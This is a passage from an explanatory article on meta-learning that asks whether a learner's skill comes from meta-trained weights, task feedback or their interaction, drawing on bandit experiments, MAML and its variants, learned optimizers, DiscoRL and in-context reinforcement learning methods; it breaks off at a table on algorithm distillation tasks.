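# Locating capability in meta-learning: trained weights, feedback, or their interaction

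## What are the outer loop and the inner loop?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which one learning process produces another. In ordinary training, an engineer chooses a learning rule and applies it to a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The rule changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Meta-learning instead produces a system that can improve on a new problem using a procedure it acquired in training. *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, 2025) uses the example of a robot cook, which practises in many kitchens with different layouts until it can quickly find its way around an unfamiliar one. The long practice across kitchens is the outer loop, and the brief search through the cupboards of the new kitchen is the inner loop.

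Suppose the robot now cooks well in the new kitchen. Its skill might come from the practice, from what it found in the cupboards, or from the two together, and it isn't obvious how to tell. To find out, we need to know exactly what each loop changes.

Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, distinguishes the loops by speed. The fast inner loop uses feedback from one task to update a model or the model's memory. Feedback here means everything the system receives from the new task, including observations, rewards, worked examples and error signals. The slow outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts the meta-trained weights, which are the numbers that determine how the inner loop learns. During meta-training, the inner loop runs inside the outer loop. During meta-testing, the experimenter freezes the meta-trained weights and runs only the inner loop, on tasks the system has not seen before.

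The idea is older than deep learning. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys many pairs of unfamiliar objects to choose between, with food always under the same object in each pair. After enough pairs, a monkey needed to see only one outcome with a new pair to choose correctly from then on. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on a machine version from 1987, and in the early 1990s he described networks that modify their own weights. Cotter and Conwell showed in 1990 that a network can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's book *Learning to Learn* (1998) gave the field its usual definition of a meta-learner as a system that improves faster on each new task, on average, than it did on earlier ones. In 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network across a family of related problems so that it learned each new one with frozen weights. Three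 papers brought these ideas into modern deep learning in 2016. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues) trained a network to train other networks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) trained agents that learn by trial and error with no change to their weights.

### The objective

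A task is one problem to learn. It can be a set of labelled pictures or an environment in which an agent acts. Learning to act in an environment is called reinforcement learning. The agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a function that maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. Beck defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps the data collected in an environment to a policy. This definition is useful because it treats the way a system learns as something with inputs, outputs and adjustable parts.

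Write $\theta$ for the meta-trained weights, $D_T$ for the feedback from a task $T$, and $A_\theta(D_T)$ for whatever the inner learner makes of that feedback. The outer loop looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \big[ L_T\big(A_\theta(D_T)\big) \big]$$

Training draws tasks from the task distribution $p(T)$. On each task, the inner learner turns feedback into a predictor or a policy, and the loss $L_T$ measures how badly the result does on that task. For tasks with rewards, the loss is the negative of the total reward. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many tasks. Notation varies between papers. Andrychowicz and colleagues and Kirsch write $\phi$ for what the outer loop sets and $\theta$ for what the inner loop changes, while Beck uses the letters the other way around, as above.

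The objective is called "bilevel" because the inner learner is often an optimisation itself. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) describes the inner loop as a search for the model weights that minimise a training loss, and the outer loop as a search for settings that make the inner search end well. These settings can be a learning rate, a loss function or the model's starting weights. In practice the inner search usually stops early, so it only finds an approximate minimum. The paper claims this pattern for many meta-learning methods, but not all. When an agent learns while its network's weights stay fixed, the code contains no explicit inner minimisation. The network is a function from histories to actions, and "inner loop" describes what that function does.

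Two features of the objective matter for assigning credit to weights or feedback. The loss applies only to $A_\theta(D_T)$, which weights and feedback produce together, so outer training never scores either one alone. In reinforcement learning, $D_T$ also depends on $\theta$, because an agent's actions partly determine what it observes.

Which rewards count in the loss also shapes the learner. Beck distinguishes settings that leave some early episodes uncounted for exploration from settings that count every reward from the first step. If early mistakes don't count, a good inner learner can spend longer exploring.

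The task distribution also acts as a prior. A prior is the probabilities assigned to a set of possibilities before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the revised probabilities after seeing it. Duan and colleagues describe the task distribution as the prior they want to distil into the agent. A Bayesian agent would keep an explicit posterior over tasks and update it after each observation, but the exact calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases. A meta-trained network needs only samples from the distribution during training, and it may learn to approximate the same updates without anyone programming them explicitly.

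### Where the inner loop keeps what it learns

The inner loop has to store its results somewhere, and there are three common choices.

The inner loop can change another network's weights. The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues receives the gradient of a second network (the direction in which each weight should move to change the error fastest) and outputs an amount to add to each of that network's weights. The optimizer's own weights stay frozen during this process. Once the second network is trained, it works without the optimizer. In closely related methods that learn an initialisation, the outer loop sets a network's starting weights, and an ordinary hand-written rule changes them on the new task.

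A recurrent network can also store information about the current task in its hidden state, an internal vector that it recomputes at each step from the previous vector and the latest input. Hochreiter and colleagues gave such a network each question together with the correct answer to the previous one, so that it could compare its previous output with that answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the previous action and the reward that followed it, so the hidden state carries what the agent has learned about the current task. They reset the hidden state at the start of every new task, which erases that information.

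The third store is the context, the text or recorded history that a model receives along with the current question. Transformers, the networks behind present-day language models, usually learn on the spot in this way. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a function of the current state and a context, which in the simplest case is the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. They use the term "in-context improvement" for performance that rises as relevant material accumulates in the context. Deleting the record returns the model to its original performance. The record can be ordinary prose. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gives a language model a story about a gambler who visits casinos and chooses between two slot machines.

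These stores differ in practice. Kirsch points out that a transformer's memory grows with the length of the sequence, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state has a fixed size. But the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convention. Kirsch also shows that activations can be read as weights that encode a program, and that some transformers are mathematically equivalent to networks that write the weights of other networks. When assigning credit, it is safer to ask which numbers the outer loop fixed in advance and which changed only after feedback arrived.

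### One frozen agent in two worlds

The smallest useful example is a two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 48 units on 20,000 such problems, each lasting 100 pulls and having its own payout probabilities. After every pull, the network received its last action, the last reward and the pull number. They then set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new problems.

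Now put one such frozen agent into two mirror-image worlds.

| | Left pays 75%, right pays 25% | Left pays 25%, right pays 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained weights | identical | identical |
| Hidden state before the first pull | identical | identical |
| Probabilities for the first choice | identical | identical |
| Rewards | more often from the left arm | more often from the right arm |
| Hidden state after many pulls | reflects a good left arm | reflects a good right arm |
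| Typical choice by the end | left | right |

If we also fix the random numbers that pick the agent's actions, the two runs cannot diverge until a reward differs. After that, their hidden states diverge, and then their choices do. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) observed this in a trained network. They tested it on two-armed bandits with payout probabilities of 25% and 75%, and of 60% and 40%. The network tried both arms before settling on the better-paying one, and it took longer when the probabilities were closer. They also plotted the network's internal activity after 100 pulls for a range of payout probabilities, and the activity varied with them.

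So the difference between choosing left and choosing right comes entirely from the feedback. But the skill also depends on the weights, which make another left pull more likely after a reward on the left. This tendency is the same in both runs, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

A short calculation shows what the weights contribute. Suppose outer training used only the two mirror-image worlds, equally often. An ideal learner starts with a prior of 1/2 that left is the good arm. A reward from the left arm is three times as likely in the left-favouring world, so one reward raises the posterior to 3/4, and a second raises it to 9/10. If the first pull of the left arm instead pays nothing, the posterior falls to 1/4, and the expected payout of the right arm rises to 62.5%, although the agent has never pulled it.

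Another ideal learner was trained on tasks whose two payout probabilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After the same failed pull, its estimate for the left arm falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and its estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2. The two learners reach different estimates from the same feedback. Trained networks only approximate these calculations, but a change in the task distribution can produce this kind of difference.

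In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that, with the weights fixed, one cannot attribute learning at test time to the algorithm that tuned them. They are right about which process is running, since the outer algorithm has stopped, and the inner one can behave quite differently. In a task whose payouts sometimes shifted quickly and sometimes held steady, the network's effective learning rate rose and fell to match, and it was orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. But this doesn't settle where the skill came from, because the weights still held the results of the outer algorithm's work.

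### Three answers and two tests

The *weights answer* holds that outer training had already put both behaviours, playing left and playing right, into the network, and that the rewards merely selected one. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis of this sort about early agents, on which the network finds the training task most similar to the current one and acts as if it were in that task. If this is correct, a bare label naming the world should do as much good as a hundred rewards, provided that training had taught the agent to use the label. Richer feedback should not help on a task for which training supplied no suitable behaviour. (Whether a selectable behaviour already counts as a capability is a further question, about what the word means.)

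The *feedback answer* is that the rewards contain the information about which arm is better, and any competent learner would extract it. If so, replacing the trained network with a textbook bandit rule should reduce performance very little, and degrading the rewards should hurt the network and the rule about equally.

The *interaction answer* is that the value of feedback depends on the learner that receives it. If this is right, the same feedback will help some learners much more than others, and the best learner for one kind of task may do badly on another. The amount of skill that the rewards contribute would then depend on the weights.

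Two kinds of experiment can help test these predictions. A feedback intervention changes, scrambles or removes the feedback but keeps the same learner. A learner intervention keeps the feedback and replaces the learner, perhaps with an untrained network, a network trained on other tasks or a hand-written rule.

Wang and colleagues removed the agent's reward input and left its other inputs in place. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task, even the easiest. This confirms that the agent needs its rewards, but it doesn't show which of the three answers is right. When each arm is equally likely to be the better one, no learner can beat chance on average without information about outcomes.

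A more revealing test would invert the rewards, reporting every win as a loss and every loss as a win. To the agent, this would look like an ordinary bandit with the odds reversed, so a working learner should settle on the arm that actually wins less often. This is a prediction from the set-up, not a result that Wang and colleagues reported. It would show that the feedback controls the direction of the behaviour, but someone who thinks the capability is in the weights could still say that the false rewards had selected the wrong ready-made behaviour. Testing that view requires feedback that calls for something outside the training tasks.

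Experiments that swap one learner for another on bandit tasks give mixed evidence about where capability lies. When the arms are independent, the view that it comes from feedback is fairly well supported. In tests by Duan and colleagues with five arms and 100 pulls, their trained agent earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.0 for UCB1, a standard hand-written rule, and 49.9 for picking arms at random. A learner has to use its rewards to do well on this task, but it hardly matters which good learner receives them.

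The choice of learner matters more when the arms are linked. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five distributions of bandits and tested them across the same five. In four of these, the payout probabilities of the two arms always summed to 1, so every pull gave information about both arms. In the fifth, the arms were independent. Agents trained on linked arms did better on all the linked tasks than the agent trained on independent arms, but worse than that agent on independent arms. The interaction answer predicts this reversal, and neither of the other answers easily explains it on its own. But performance didn't depend only on how closely training matched the test. Agents trained on easy or medium linked bandits did as well as the agent trained on hard ones, or slightly better, when tested on hard bandits, while training on hard bandits transferred poorly to the other distributions.

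Two learners can receive exactly the same feedback when it is a fixed set of examples, but two agents playing the same bandit usually can't, because they pull different arms and so see different rewards. An experimenter can hold the environment fixed, as in the comparisons above, but then any gap between the learners includes differences in how they explore. Alternatively, the experimenter can replay one agent's recorded history to another, which isolates what each learner infers from the same evidence but ignores its skill in gathering evidence.

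Another of Wang and colleagues' bandits shows how large this effect can be. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One arm paid 5 and nine arms paid 1. The last arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm paid 5. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first, accepting a low immediate reward, and then pulled the best arm four times. That strategy earns about 20.5 on average, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the best turns up earns 11. An agent gets the information only if it pulls the informative arm, so even in the same environment, feedback depends partly on the agent's choices.

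## When the inner loop rewrites a network's weights, where is the skill stored?

The bandit agents kept what they learned in a hidden state, so a reset erased it. When the inner loop changes a network's weights instead, the result lasts. Researchers can compare each layer before and after learning, which makes it fairly easy to find where a skill is stored, but the skill's location doesn't necessarily show what put it there.

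Outer training can supply the inner loop with a starting point or with an update rule. Write $w_t$ for the weights of the network that performs the task, after $t$ steps of the inner loop. However those steps work, the network ends up with

$$w_N = w_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \Delta w_t$$

If outer training supplies a starting point, then $w_0 = \theta$, and a hand-written rule produces the changes $\Delta w_t$. If it supplies an update rule, $w_0$ is usually random, and $\theta$ determines how gradients from the new task turn into $\Delta w_t$.

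### A learned starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, the best-known method for learning a starting point. Each task comes with a support set of examples to learn from and a query set to check the result. The inner loop takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With a single step, the new weights are

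$$w_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_T^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop measures the loss of these new weights on the query set and moves the starting point to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_T L_T^{\text{query}}(w_T)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so a starting point counts as good only if the network performs well after that step.

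In a toy example with a single weight, MAML's starting weight ends up storing what the inner step can't supply. Suppose task A has the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss $(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Ordinary training on both together would settle at $w = 2/3$. MAML instead optimizes the loss after an inner step, here one gradient step per task with $\alpha = 1/2$. A step on task B lands exactly on 1 from any starting point, while a step on task A only halves the distance to 0. The best starting point for MAML is therefore 0, the optimum for task A, and task B has no influence on it.

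Finn and her co-authors described their method in two ways. In the first, outer training builds features that suit many tasks, so a new task needs little more than a change to the top layer. In the second, outer training finds weights at which the loss is very sensitive to small changes, so a short step lowers the loss a lot. These descriptions suggest different places to look for the skill.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested which of them fits. They used MiniImageNet, a set of photographs with 64 classes for training and others held back. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, the network receives one labelled picture from each of five new classes and must sort further pictures into those classes. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Their network had a body of four convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and a final layer called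 the head, which turns the features into a choice of class. The head has to change on every task because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary. Its first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The experiment therefore tested whether the body also has to change.

They trained the network with ordinary MAML, then stopped the inner loop from changing the body at test time. They also tried several ablations that were more drastic.

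| What happens on the new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers adapt (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the head adapts; body frozen at test time | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the head adapts, in training and at test time (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights change; head removed (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| As NIL, but with an untrained, random body | 32.9% | 43.2% |

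Freezing the body lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one example per class and by 2.1 points with five. The 2.1-point drop is larger than the reported spread of about half a point, so adapting the body did help a little, but it accounts for only a small part of the 43 points that separate MAML from guessing. The layers were also compared directly before and after adaptation. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the body's layers scored above 0.9, while the head scored below 0.5. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

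NIL (No Inner Loop) discards the head and compares the features of a new picture with those of the labelled ones, giving more weight to the labels of similar pictures. Accuracy stays about the same even though no gradient step takes place.

The row with random weights is a learner intervention, meaning that the network changes while the labelled pictures stay the same. With five examples per class, the labels lift a random network 23 points above chance, and outer training adds another 19. These gains depend on the order in which labels and outer training are added, so they can't be read as shares of the credit. If outer training came first, it would add nothing to the score, because without labels even the best body leaves the network at chance.

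Raghu and colleagues also found that the inner loop matters more during training than at test time. When they trained the same body by ordinary classification on all the training classes and tested it with the NIL method, it reached 54.4% with five examples. When they trained it on all the few-shot tasks at once, with no inner loop and no task-specific head, it reached 34.2%, worse than random features. The body learned good features when a head adapted to each task during training, although it doesn't need such a head at test time.

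### When the body has to change

These results describe MAML on benchmarks whose test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) argues that reusing features works only under that condition, and introduces a method that can't rely on it as heavily. Unlike ANIL, BOIL updates the body in the inner loop and leaves the head fixed, so the features of each class have to move to the region that the head already assigns to that class. The table shows accuracy with five examples per class.

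| Trained on → tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet → MiniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Cars → Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| MiniImageNet → Cars | 44.6% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Cars → MiniImageNet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |

BOIL's lead is largest when the network is trained and tested on cars, so a change of subject can't fully explain it. Of the two transfers in the table, the one from cars to general photographs shows the larger lead. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the other two methods, but add that BOIL's best result still beat the others' best when each method had its own settings. BOIL lost narrowly to ANIL on one standard benchmark with a single example per class.

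They then removed the head, as in NIL, and measured accuracy on MiniImageNet using the features alone. MAML's features gave 64.6% before the inner step and 64.5% after it. BOIL's gave 32.0% before and 64.6% after. Almost all of the change happened in the last layer of the body. The lower layers kept producing much the same features, so BOIL also reuses features, but only in those layers.

In one sense the feedback supplied the missing 33 points, since they appeared only after the network had learned from the new examples. But the feedback was 25 labelled pictures and a single gradient step, which is very little to build features from. In the one-weight example, the outer loop could only choose a starting point, but in a large network it can also choose that point so that the gradient there points in a useful direction. This is the second of the two descriptions that Finn and colleagues gave.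 A test of the weights before adaptation will find the skill in a MAML network and mostly miss it in a BOIL network, although both depend heavily on outer training.

### A learned update rule

A learned optimizer leaves the starting point alone and replaces the rule:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + g_\theta(\nabla_t, h_t)$$

Here $\nabla_t$ is the gradient on the current task, and $h_t$ is the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients. In the version by Andrychowicz and colleagues, $g_\theta$ is a recurrent network with two layers of 20 units each. The same network updates every weight separately, with a separate memory for each, so it can train networks of different sizes. It receives gradients but not the images or labels.

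"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" meta-trained an optimizer on 100-step runs of training a small network to read handwritten digits. The optimizer beat the standard hand-designed update rules, and it stayed ahead when the runs lasted 200 steps or when the network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. It failed when the network used a different activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. This change altered how the network responded to training, even though the digits were the same.

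Changing the data hurt performance much less. In a test with photographs, an optimizer meta-trained only on some classes worked nearly as well on the remaining classes as one trained without that restriction. Together, these results suggest that the optimizer had learned regularities in how a particular kind of network trains, and little about what the pictures show.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) then meta-trained an update rule, *VeLO*, on many kinds of network. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips running for a month. In VeLO, a larger recurrent network takes in information about each layer and generates a tiny network that updates that layer's individual weights. The larger network also receives the current loss and the fraction of training completed, so it can change its behaviour during a run. Metz and colleagues compared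 VeLO with Adam, the usual hand-written rule, which scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. They tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and did not tune VeLO. VeLO was still faster on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times faster on about half. They noted that the test tasks resembled those used in meta-training.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) then tested VeLO in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* on four larger jobs from an independent benchmark, against five hand-written rules at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four. Its results also turned out to depend on a setting, the number of steps in the run, which the user must enter in advance. When Rezk and colleagues entered 75% of the available budget, VeLO met the training target on an advertising dataset and missed it on a molecular one. When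 they entered 100%, the results swapped.

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) had more success with a rule that is less fully learned. The user sets the step size, and the rule rescales the learned network's output to a standard size at every step. The rule also uses two existing hand-written components: orthogonalization, which stops a few directions from dominating an update, and a version of Adam for biases and other one-dimensional parameters. The learned part is a network with two layers of eight units. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and the longest run had 2,000 steps.

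They then used the frozen rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in meta-training, which had included no language tasks. Training stayed stable, and they report that the rule did better than VeLO and a tuned Adam. The rule also ran for 50,000 steps on an image task, 25 times its longest run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

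One of Moudgil and colleagues' comparisons comes close to isolating how much of this success comes from the learned part. It compares the learned rule with Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer that applies the same orthogonalization to momentum, a running average of past gradients. They matched the two optimizers in every other respect and used each to train a language model with 124 million parameters. The learned rule was ahead for most of the run, but the final validation losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for the learned rule and 3.3564 for Muon. With its default scaling, Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

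The optimizer in Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, is an even starker case of short training and long use. It keeps averages $S_h$ of the gradients from separate stretches of the run, recent and old, and a network with about 37,000 parameters chooses a coefficient $\alpha_h$ for each:

$$\Delta w_t = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

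Choi and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. They then used it to train BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps. BERT-Tiny finished with a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 when trained with Adam.

Adam ran with its default settings in that comparison, so tuning might have closed some of the gap. Adam also trained the model's input and output layers, while the learned rule trained the rest. When the learned rule updated every layer, it did worse than Adam, finishing at 3.889 against 3.815. The same reversal occurred on a small GPT model. The rule therefore remained usable over a run more than 600 times longer than those in its training, but it beat Adam on language only when Adam handled the input and output layers.

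### Learning the targets

All of these optimizers start from a gradient, which requires a loss. The loss is easy to define for labelled pictures but less obvious in reinforcement learning, because a reward doesn't show which action the agent should have taken. Hand-written algorithms deal with this by training the agent to predict something useful, such as the total reward it can expect from each state, and using the predictions to decide which actions to encourage. A meta-learned algorithm can make that decision instead.

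Learned Policy Gradient, an early example from 2020, replaces the usual update with a recurrent network that reads a stretch of experience backwards (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*). For each step, the network receives the reward, whether the episode ended, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and the probability that the agent had given to its action. It also receives the vectors that the agent outputs for the current and next states. These vectors have no preassigned meaning, but they let the network pass information about later outcomes back to earlier states, as predictions of future reward do in hand-written algorithms.

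DiscoRL develops this idea on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team unconnected with BOIL, published it in *Nature*.

1. An agent's network outputs a policy, along with extra predictions that have no meaning fixed in advance.
2. The agent acts in its environment and collects rewards.
3. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines a loss for both the policy and the predictions. In other words, it sets the targets towards which the agent's outputs should move.
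4. The agent changes its weights to reduce that loss.
5. Many agents do this at the same time in different environments, all with the same meta-network. The outer loop measures how well they perform and calculates how the meta-network should change to make them perform better.
6. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents elsewhere.

The meta-network begins with random weights, so the first targets are arbitrary. The extra predictions become useful only because some targets produce better agents. In the finished system, the team found that these predictions carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards, and about how uncertain the policy would soon be.

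The team discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. A score on those same games shows how well the rule does on its own training environments, even though each agent starts afresh. Other environments are a better test, especially since learned reinforcement learning algorithms often transfer poorly, as Goldie and colleagues point out. The team tried Disco57 on two collections that had played no part in its discovery: ProcGen, whose game levels a program generates, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, games that neither had met. They report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, and that it improved as the training environments became more numerous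 and varied. (How many training tasks a general learner needs is a question for a later section.)

The team calls these tests "zero-shot", meaning that the rule stays fixed. The agent in NetHack still starts out unable to play and has to learn from its own rewards.

### Deleting the optimizer

Deleting VeLO, Celo2 or DiscoRL's meta-network after training ends does not affect the trained network. The ability to continue an English sentence is in the language model's 1.3 billion weights, and the ability to play a game is in the agent's weights. Skills held only in a context, by contrast, disappear when the context is removed.

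In MAML, the meta-trained weights become the network's own, so they can't be deleted separately. If we subtracted these starting weights from the finished network and kept only what the inner loop had changed, we would have a fitted head and almost no features for it to use. A meta-trained starting point therefore makes up most of the finished network, whereas a learned update rule can be removed once the inner loop is done.

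Deleting a learned optimizer after training can show that the skill is stored in the network's weights, but it doesn't show how the optimizer contributed to that skill. A network trained with Adam, or with any other optimizer, good or bad, would also keep its skill after the optimizer was deleted. To identify the learned optimizer's contribution, we need to keep the network, its starting weights and the data fixed and swap in a hand-written optimizer. The learned optimizer might add information about the task itself, help the network reach the same skill sooner, or let it reach a level of skill that it never attains with the hand-written optimizer on that data.

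There is a strong case that the learned optimizer doesn't store the content of the skill. Celo2's two layers of eight units are far too small to hold the knowledge in a language model, and their training involved no text. In the optimizer by Choi and colleagues, every update is a weighted sum of gradients from the current task, so without data the network's weights don't change. If the labels were shuffled, the optimizer should train the network to fit the shuffled labels, just as Adam would.

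But a rule can still influence which of many possible solutions the network reaches. In tests by Rezk and colleagues, Adam and a close relative, NAdamW, trained the same type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both reached a training loss of 0.047, but on pictures held back from training, Adam's loss was 1.94 and NAdamW's was 1.63. VeLO had the lowest loss of all six rules on the held-back pictures, although it fitted the training examples less closely than Adam did and its meta-training had rewarded only low training loss. The rule's influence affects how well a network recognises cats or cars, even though it isn't knowledge of them.

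Speed is the advantage usually claimed for learned optimizers, and the evidence for it is mixed. VeLO's fourfold speed-up came on tasks like those it was trained on, and Rezk and colleagues found no consistent speed-up on the larger jobs. Step counts can also be misleading because a step takes longer with some optimizers than with others. On the small GPT model, each step with Choi and colleagues' optimizer took about 2.3 times as long as a step with Adam, so it would have to cut the number of steps by more than half to match Adam's total training time.

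The evidence that learned optimizers extend reach is weakest in the cleanest comparisons. Celo2's final advantage over a well-tuned Muon was 0.0005. A learned rule can also reduce reach. When Moudgil and colleagues trained Atari agents with a hand-written reinforcement learning algorithm, VeLO stalled at a much lower score than Adam, while Celo2 roughly matched Adam. For ordinary supervised training, then, a good hand-written rule can get most of the same skill from the same data as a learned one, which is close to what the feedback answer predicts.

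The case that DiscoRL extends reach is stronger, because a rule that sets the targets has more influence than one that only adjusts the steps. This is also harder to test, because DiscoRL agents, like the bandit agents, partly choose their own feedback. If a DiscoRL agent outscores one trained by a hand-written algorithm, the learned rule may have used the rewards better, or it may have led the agent to states where the rewards were more informative.

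## What do agents that learn in context bring to a new task?

An agent trained with DiscoRL brings only a learning rule to a new game. Agents that learn in context keep the same weights from task to task, so whatever they bring is in those weights before the first action. What the weights contain depends on how the outer loop trained them, and researchers mainly use three training methods: RL², algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

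### Three training recipes

Duan and colleagues trained their bandit agents with RL². The outer loop draws a task and lets the agent play it for several episodes in a row, which together make up a trial. Each episode starts afresh, but the task stays the same. At every step, a recurrent network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next and loses it only when the trial ends. The loss is the negative of the total reward over the whole trial:

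$$L_{\text{RL}^2}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The sum runs over every step of every episode in the trial, with discount factor $\gamma$. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the weights change only once every few episodes, while the hidden state adapts throughout.

Scoring the whole trial makes exploration worthwhile. One of Duan and colleagues' tasks was a maze with a hidden target, where the best plan was to search during the first episode and walk straight to the target in later ones. If an agent lost its memory after every episode, finding the target would not help it in later ones.

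The objective also teaches the agent how to use a limited number of episodes. In randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, RL² earned an average total reward of 156.2 over 10 episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-written algorithm. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best hand-written algorithm earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² does better in the short trials because ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 numbers that describe such an environment, so stopping exploration early earns more reward. That strategy has to come from the weights, because the trial would be nearly over by the time the agent could learn it from its rewards in the new environment.

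The outer loop in RL² may not find the best learner that the network can represent. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the trained agent earned 438.9, while the Gittins index, a near-optimal hand-written method, earned 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as the method itself, so the network could represent a better algorithm than reinforcement learning had found.

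Algorithm distillation relies entirely on copying. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, describe the following procedure:

1. Draw a task and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on it from scratch. Record every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
2. Repeat this on many tasks.
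3. Train a transformer to predict each recorded action from the history that came before it, using stretches of history that span several episodes.
4. Freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context. Let it act, and add what happens to the context.

The loss measures how badly the transformer predicts the recorded actions:

$$L_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

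Here $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that the original algorithm (the "source") took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to that point. Rewards appear only inside the history, and the loss doesn't favor high rewards over low ones. The transformer improves on new tasks because it was trained to predict the source's actions, and predicting them accurately requires predicting some of the source's improvement.

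Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, which needs no record of learning. For each training task, they collect a set of experience $D$, which can come from random actions. They then pick a state $s$ and label it with $a^*$, the best action for that state in that task. The transformer learns to predict the label:

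$$L_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \log P_\theta\big(a^* \mid s, D_j\big)\Big]$$

$D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the experience, so the transformer is trained on both short and long records. On a new task, it can either read a fixed record and choose the action it predicts is most probable, or start with an empty record and gather its own experience by sampling each action from its predicted probabilities.

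*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) describes such training methods in one framework, where one algorithm gathers the experience and another supplies the actions to predict. In algorithm distillation, the same algorithm does both. In DPT, an expert who already knows the task supplies the actions. DPT's outer loop therefore receives information that no agent inside the task has, and someone has to work out the right actions for every training task in advance.

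### What algorithm distillation puts in the weights

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can't solve just by looking, because something important is hidden and only the rewards reveal it.

| Task | What the agent has to find out | Reward | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | which of 10 arms pay well | payout of the chosen arm | UCB |
| Dark Room | the goal square on a 9×9 grid | 1 for every step on the goal | A3C |
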